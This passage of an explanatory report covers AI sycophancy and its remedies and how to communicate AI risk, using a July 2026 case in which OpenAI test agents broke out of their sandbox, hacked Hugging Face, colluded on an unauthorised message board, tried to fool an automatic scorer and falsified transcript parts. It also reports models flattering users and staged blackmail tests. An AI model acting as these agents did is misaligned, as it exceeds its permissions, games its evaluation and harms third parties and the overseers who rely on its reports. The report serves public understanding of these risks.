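The polls are also an imperfect standard. Just over half of the proposals come from the forum on chatbots that Meta sponsored in 2023, and Hewitt and colleagues warn that polls on fast-changing subjects such as AI can go out of date. They also appear to use participants' changes in opinion without subtracting those of the poll's own control group, so the standard may include changes that would have happened anyway. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge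 that a different random sample might have changed its mind differently, and that a chatbot could move people in the same direction as a poll by using bad arguments. They advise developers not to train chatbots to match the polls.

None of the 65 proposals concerns catastrophic AI risk. Even if one did, agreement between a chatbot and a deliberative poll wouldn't show that either had judged the size of the risk correctly.

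### Remedies, and chatbots that overcorrect

Telling a chatbot not to be sycophantic doesn't reliably work. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked six models contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a remark suggesting that the answer was yes or that it was no. Their score is

S = log₁₀ (share of yes answers when the user suggests yes / share when the user suggests no).

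The sycophancy score is 0 if the user's remark makes no difference, and 1 if the model says yes ten times as often when the user suggests yes. Adding the instruction "Do not be sycophantic" reduced the score somewhat for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, but increased it for Llama 4 Scout. The instruction helped least when the user sounded certain, which is when the models were most sycophantic.

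A more elaborate method worked better. The researchers showed each model ten worked examples in which it had to consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, and then what it would say if it ignored the user's view. When users sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. It had said yes about 25 times as often when the user suggested yes, and this fell to only about 5% more often. Most of the other models came close to zero, though Gemma 3 was harder to correct. The models gave one-word final answers, so it is unclear whether the method would also keep a long explanation from leaving out unwelcome evidence.

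Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how such a remedy can go too far. It already tended to contradict users slightly, and the worked examples strengthened that tendency. When users sounded certain, its score was −0.374, meaning it said yes less than half as often to people who suggested yes as to people who suggested no. Its answers therefore depend on the user's opinion as much as a flatterer's do. Such a chatbot would tell an AI enthusiast about the dangers and an anxious parent that they are overblown, and both might mistake this for independence.

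A chatbot that always disagrees is no more informative than one that always agrees. If the man who was 60% sure that AI risk is exaggerated had heard three opposing points and given them the same weight, he would have ended up 16% sure. But a chatbot that always disagrees would have found three points against him whether he was right or wrong. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people who saw sequences chosen to contradict their guess found the rule about half as often as people who saw random ones. The random sequences helped more because they didn't depend on the guess.

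Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first instructions come closer to this kind of independence. They told the chatbot to judge each claim on its merits, stay respectful, and change its position only for new evidence or a good reason. On one test, where 50% would be neutral, it agreed with users' stated views 54.8% of the time, compared with 71.7% without the instructions. Bhalla and Gligorić found instructions unreliable, but Naveed and Fain tested a different model with much fuller instructions, which may explain the apparent conflict. The poor ratings may be a bigger obstacle, because a company that competes for users has little reason to adopt a version they like less.

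Users can reduce sycophancy somewhat by how they phrase a request. In Bhalla and Gligorić's tests, confident commands triggered sycophancy most strongly, and questions were among the weakest triggers. With Gemma 3 and a user who sounded certain, the score was 0.86 for commands and 0.23 for questions. The Pander Score results are consistent with this, so it is safer to ask how likely an AI catastrophe is before asking for a speech about it.

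A user who has already given her opinion can start a new conversation, with memory of earlier chats switched off, and ask as though she held the opposite view. If the chatbot changes its risk estimate or main reasons, it was probably adjusting its answer to her opinion. An answer that stays the same still needs to be checked against another source, since a chatbot can give everyone the same wrong answer.

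## How can a particular AI risk be explained to a non-specialist?

Readers interpret new facts about a risk through what they already believe about it, so a writer needs to find out what they believe. Researchers who study other hazards have developed ways to do this, and have measured how people misread words such as "likely" and how a writer's admission of uncertainty affects readers' trust. None of the main studies was about AI, so using them to explain an event such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involves some guesswork.

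### Finding out what readers believe

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. It decays within days, so a house becomes safe once its owner keeps new gas out. But when researchers interviewed Americans, some thought radon would contaminate a house permanently. Someone who believes this has little reason to test for radon, however well she understands the risk of cancer.

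Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman (2002) set out a method for finding such beliefs in *Risk Communication*. They call a person's rough picture of how a hazard works a mental model. Their method has five steps:

1. Specialists draw a diagram of what causes the harm and what can prevent it.
2. Researchers interview a few dozen lay people. They begin with open questions such as "Tell me about radon", so that the questions don't suggest the answers.
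3. A larger sample answers a questionnaire, which shows how common each belief is.
4. Writers compare the beliefs with the diagram and cover the gaps and mistakes that matter most to readers' decisions.
5. Members of the public read the draft, and the writers revise it where people misunderstand.

The fourth step means leaving out interesting facts that wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. In a test of radon brochures, about half of the US government version's readers couldn't say how to reduce a high radon level, while readers of brochures based on the interviews generally could.

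No published study seems to take AI risk through all five steps, but researchers have done parts of the work. The FrameWorks Institute interviewed people about AI, though it had already decided which way it wanted to move public discussion. Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction, and some said that AI is not a threat yet, which is the kind of belief the interviews are meant to uncover.

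The first step would be harder for AI than for radon, because specialists disagree about how the harm would happen. A diagram could begin with three conditions that Yoshua Bengio names in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The conditions are a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The diagram would then have to show what affects each condition and which of these links specialists dispute.

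The fourth step is also awkward, since a homeowner can test for radon but a nurse who learns about the risk of losing control of AI can't do much about it at home. She can vote, write to a politician or be more careful with AI at work. For a voter, the most useful facts may be whether companies have to report accidents and who checks their safety tests. An office manager needs to know what could go wrong if an AI agent can access the company's files.

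### Words, numbers and admitted uncertainty

The IPCC's reports on climate science define "very likely" as a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences from these reports conveyed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up the official meanings. When the sentences included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", the answers came closer to the intended meanings, though many still missed them.

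Readers may therefore underestimate a large risk and overestimate a small one. Suppose a writer believes that an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening within ten years and calls it "very unlikely". A reader who takes this to mean 20% thinks the danger is ten times as large as the writer does, although the writer meant to be reassuring.

A number helps only if the writer says where it comes from. The available numbers for AI's long-run risks are specialists' opinions, which vary widely. In AI Impacts' latest survey, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Giving both figures, instead of writing "experts see a real risk", helps readers see that these are opinions and not measurements.

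Writers may worry that admitting so much uncertainty will reduce their readers' trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), they compared plain figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming with figures accompanied by a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and their source fell only slightly. The drop came mostly from uncertainty expressed in words, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, and less from numerical ranges.

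Those results are encouraging, but the experiments were about how precisely someone had measured a fact, while much of the uncertainty about AI comes from disagreement between specialists. A review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) found that news of disagreement between scientists tended to have worse effects on audiences than error ranges did. A writer may therefore lose some trust by reporting the dispute about AI, but hiding it to keep that trust would mislead people.

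### Informing people and recruiting them

In *Five rules for evidence communication* (2020), Michael Blastland, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and three colleagues advise scientists to inform people rather than persuade them. Their other rules are to offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainty, state how good the evidence is, and warn people in advance about misleading claims. They accept that persuasion is sometimes right, for example in a public health emergency. The article did not test the rules together.

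John Kerr and colleagues later tested a close version of these rules in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022). British participants read either a persuasive message or a balanced one that followed most of the rules. They trusted the balanced message about Covid-19 vaccines as much as the persuasive one, and the balanced message about nuclear power more. But participants were more likely to vote for nuclear power if they had read the persuasive message, so a campaigner who cared only about votes would choose that message even though people trusted it less.

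The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises people who want to talk about the subject with friends or strangers to avoid jargon and exaggeration, listen first and admit what they don't know. Much of its advice fits the research.

Other parts of the advice aim to persuade. The recommended summary is that many experts expect AI far smarter than people soon, and that there is "a good chance" we won't be able to control it. One listener may take "a good chance" to mean 20% and another 70%, and neither will learn that some specialists consider the danger tiny. The advice also recommends listening, partly because a person's worries can be "natural entry points to sharing your perspective". A speaker may then treat someone's fear of losing her job as a worry about humanity losing control. In the mental models method, the interviews help to decide what the explanation should say,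 whereas here listening helps the speaker deliver a message that is already fixed.

The advice also includes offering hope, because fear alone leaves people hopeless, and mentioning that they can write to their representatives. This may well be good advice for a campaign group, which can legitimately seek support. But a speaker who is trying to inform should include hopeful facts because they are true and relevant, whether or not the listener needs cheering up. The page's list of "real incidents" includes AI blackmailing people. The best-known cases happened in staged tests with invented companies and employees, and a listener who isn't told this will probably picture a real victim.

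Academic research on risk communication doesn't always separate helping people understand a risk from changing their behaviour. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review for groups that work on existential risk, lists these as two different functions. But it calls "inform people about AI risk" too broad a goal, and suggests informing people in order to motivate them to choose careers in reducing the risk. Under that goal, an explanation that a reader fully understood would still fail if she kept her present job.

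### Three accounts of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published an outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The UN panel's brief followed in September.

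Someone who wanted to play down the danger might write:

> In July 2026, an AI program taking a computer-security test at OpenAI looked for the answers online and ended up on another company's servers. OpenAI had switched off its usual protections, so the program was only carrying out its task. It was not trying to cause harm, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing. OpenAI found the problem, fixed it and published a full report. This was the kind of security lapse every company has, and we can learn nothing about future AI from it.

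Someone who wanted to frighten people might write:

> In July 2026, 1,200 AI agents escaped from OpenAI, hacked the company Hugging Face and hid the evidence. The agents had formed a secret society, sacrificed members for the good of the group and turned against their makers. OpenAI took more than a week to notice. The agents left self-copying code all over the internet. The UN has confirmed that humans are losing control of AI, and the next attack could wipe us out.

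A more accurate account of about the same length would be:

> In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in a hacking test at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, without any human directing them. OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards and missed warning signs. Outside investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Experts disagree about whether this was corporate negligence or a new kind of danger. Nobody can reliably say how likely more capable AI is to escape human control.

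### What happened

METR found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Describing the agents as one program downplays what happened by hiding that they worked together, while saying that all 1,200 took part in the attack exaggerates it.

The 700 attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. If there were 20,000 agents, 700 would be 3.5%. Most of the others apparently never came across the message board, so they can't be counted as having refused. Most of the attackers were copies of a single internal model. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, estimates in his summary that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity. Seven hundred copies of one model are weaker evidence about AI in general than 700 different systems would be, much as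 700 cars with the same faulty brake are evidence of only one design fault.

Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Saying that they "ended up on another company's servers" is therefore too mild. OpenAI says the attack didn't affect its own customers' data, but the company attacked was Hugging Face.

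The dismissive account credits OpenAI with finding the problem but omits the date. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face announced the breach. The inflated account is therefore right that OpenAI took more than a week to notice. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

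New facts also kept coming out. In mid-September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents had searched the site for weaknesses as early as May. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that a changed account is not a failure if the correction is dated, because readers can then see who knew what and when. He adds that plain language can make an inaccurate report easier to read but not more accurate.

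The claim about self-copying code comes from the American entrepreneur Andrew Yang, who said that sources at an AI company had confirmed it. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* repeated the claim but noted that it was unconfirmed. The inflated account leaves out that the claim came from Yang and that it was unconfirmed.

### What investigators inferred

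Nobody can observe an AI agent's motive directly. Investigators inferred it from what the agents did and wrote while working on their tasks, so the accurate account says that investigators "think" the agents were trying to learn about the scoring.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports had said that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but they already had a way of producing the answers and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as a main reason for the attack, though it also says that beliefs about the scorer kept the agents going. The attack did not improve their scores.

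Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models before the attack, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This helps explain the agents' persistence, but it doesn't support the claim that the program was "only doing its job". METR found that agents joined the attack even though they had recognised that it was outside their task. According to OpenAI, some other agents declined to take part.

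The dismissive account is that the program meant no harm. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who said in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which is a fair description of some of its behaviour. But harmless intentions are no easier to establish than hostile ones, and the agents did break into a company. The inflated account, which describes "sacrificed members", also has some basis. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others and called this a sacrifice, though the most they stood to lose was a test score.

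The agents were mostly trying to deceive an automatic scorer, so two accounts of their concealment that seem contradictory can both be true. According to the UN brief, as quoted by Common Dreams, the agents went to "extreme lengths to conceal the evidence" of cheating. Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They managed to falsify small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, but METR didn't see them alter the original records after the fact. The phrase "covered their tracks" suggests that they succeeded and that they were hiding from people.

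METR's findings are limited too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

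### Who or what was to blame

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". In their view, a company gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They want companies to be legally liable and object to treating the attack as a technical mystery. In *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, Hendrix (2026) reports that many observers thought OpenAI was shifting the blame to its AI when the company called the incident unprecedented.

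OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the attack mainly as a security issue but later understood that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. The UN panel's press release includes both explanations. It calls neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson and says the graver concern is training that can lead agents to adopt their own goals.

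In one of its later tests, OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This result could support either side. People who blame the company can say it left off a protection that works, while people who blame the training can say the protection only suppressed a tendency that was still there. OpenAI also made this measurement itself, after the event.

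The dispute affects the choice of verbs. The UN brief says it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for behaviour, without implying a humanlike mind. Tucker and colleagues reply that the brief departs from this when it describes agents as acting "willingly". In Hou and colleagues' experiment, human-like wording made no detectable difference to readers' views of AI, so a few such verbs probably do little harm. But "turned against their makers" describes a rebellion that no investigator reported, and a writer can easily avoid the phrase.

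### What the attack implies about future AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the summary of its brief. It noted that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones. So the UN has not "confirmed that humans are losing control", but the panel doesn't support the dismissive claim that we can learn nothing from the attack either. The brief, as quoted by Tucker and colleagues, says that some experts consider outcomes such as human extinction plausible, while others dismiss them as highly unlikely.

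Bayes' rule shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a reader is considering the claim that AI agents will become too hard for even careful companies to control. After the attack,

new odds = old odds × R,

where R is how many times more likely such an attack was if the claim is true than if it is false. If she gave the claim a 10% chance, her odds were 1 to 9. With R = 3 they become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. But if she thinks a careless company would have had this accident either way, then R = 1 and she should stay at 10%.

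The dismissive account assumes that R is exactly 1, and the inflated one treats the attack as proof. Specialists hold a range of views between these two. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Tucker and colleagues would presumably put R close to 1. The accurate account leaves readers to judge the value of R, which some will find unsatisfying.

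### Testing the explanation

A writer can start by asking a few people to read the draft aloud and say what they think each sentence means. If several believe that the agents were in public use, or that a human hacker was giving orders, the draft needs another sentence. A larger test would randomly assign readers to the dismissive, inflated or accurate account, or to none, and ask them all the same questions.

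Questions about the facts should include statements that sound alarming and statements that sound reassuring, with some true and some false in each group. Otherwise a frightened reader could score well just by agreeing with everything alarming.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds alarming | OpenAI staff had noticed some of the behaviour in May | The agents stole OpenAI customers' data |
| Sounds reassuring | Some agents declined to join the attack | OpenAI stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face |

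A reader who accepts both alarming statements and rejects both reassuring ones gets two out of four right, as does a reader who does the opposite. Only someone who learned what happened can expect to do better. The accurate account above lets readers judge only the last statement, because it says that the agents hacked Hugging Face. The other two accounts also say that the agents got into another company's systems, so their readers might do just as well. A writer who thinks that readers need the other facts would have to make room for them.

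Readers should also estimate the range of specialist opinion. It is better to ask them what the least worried quarter and the most worried quarter of researchers said than to ask for "the experts' view", which would invite a single number. Based on AI Impacts' survey, someone who guesses 20% and 30% has the upper figure nearly right but wrongly thinks that specialists broadly agree. The accurate account would probably fail this test as well, because readers learn from it that experts disagree but not by how much.

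Finally, researchers can ask readers to name one discovery that would make them more worried about losing control of AI and one that would make them less worried. A similar attack by a system with all its normal safeguards switched on might be a good answer to the first question. A good answer to the second might be an independent test confirming that those safeguards make such attacks 100 times rarer. Researchers could then show people a report of one of these discoveries, clearly labelled as hypothetical, and check whether their estimates move in the direction they had said. Naming such discoveries may be harder for readers of the dismissive account, in which the attack has no bearing on future AI, and for readers of the inflated account, in which the matter is already settled.
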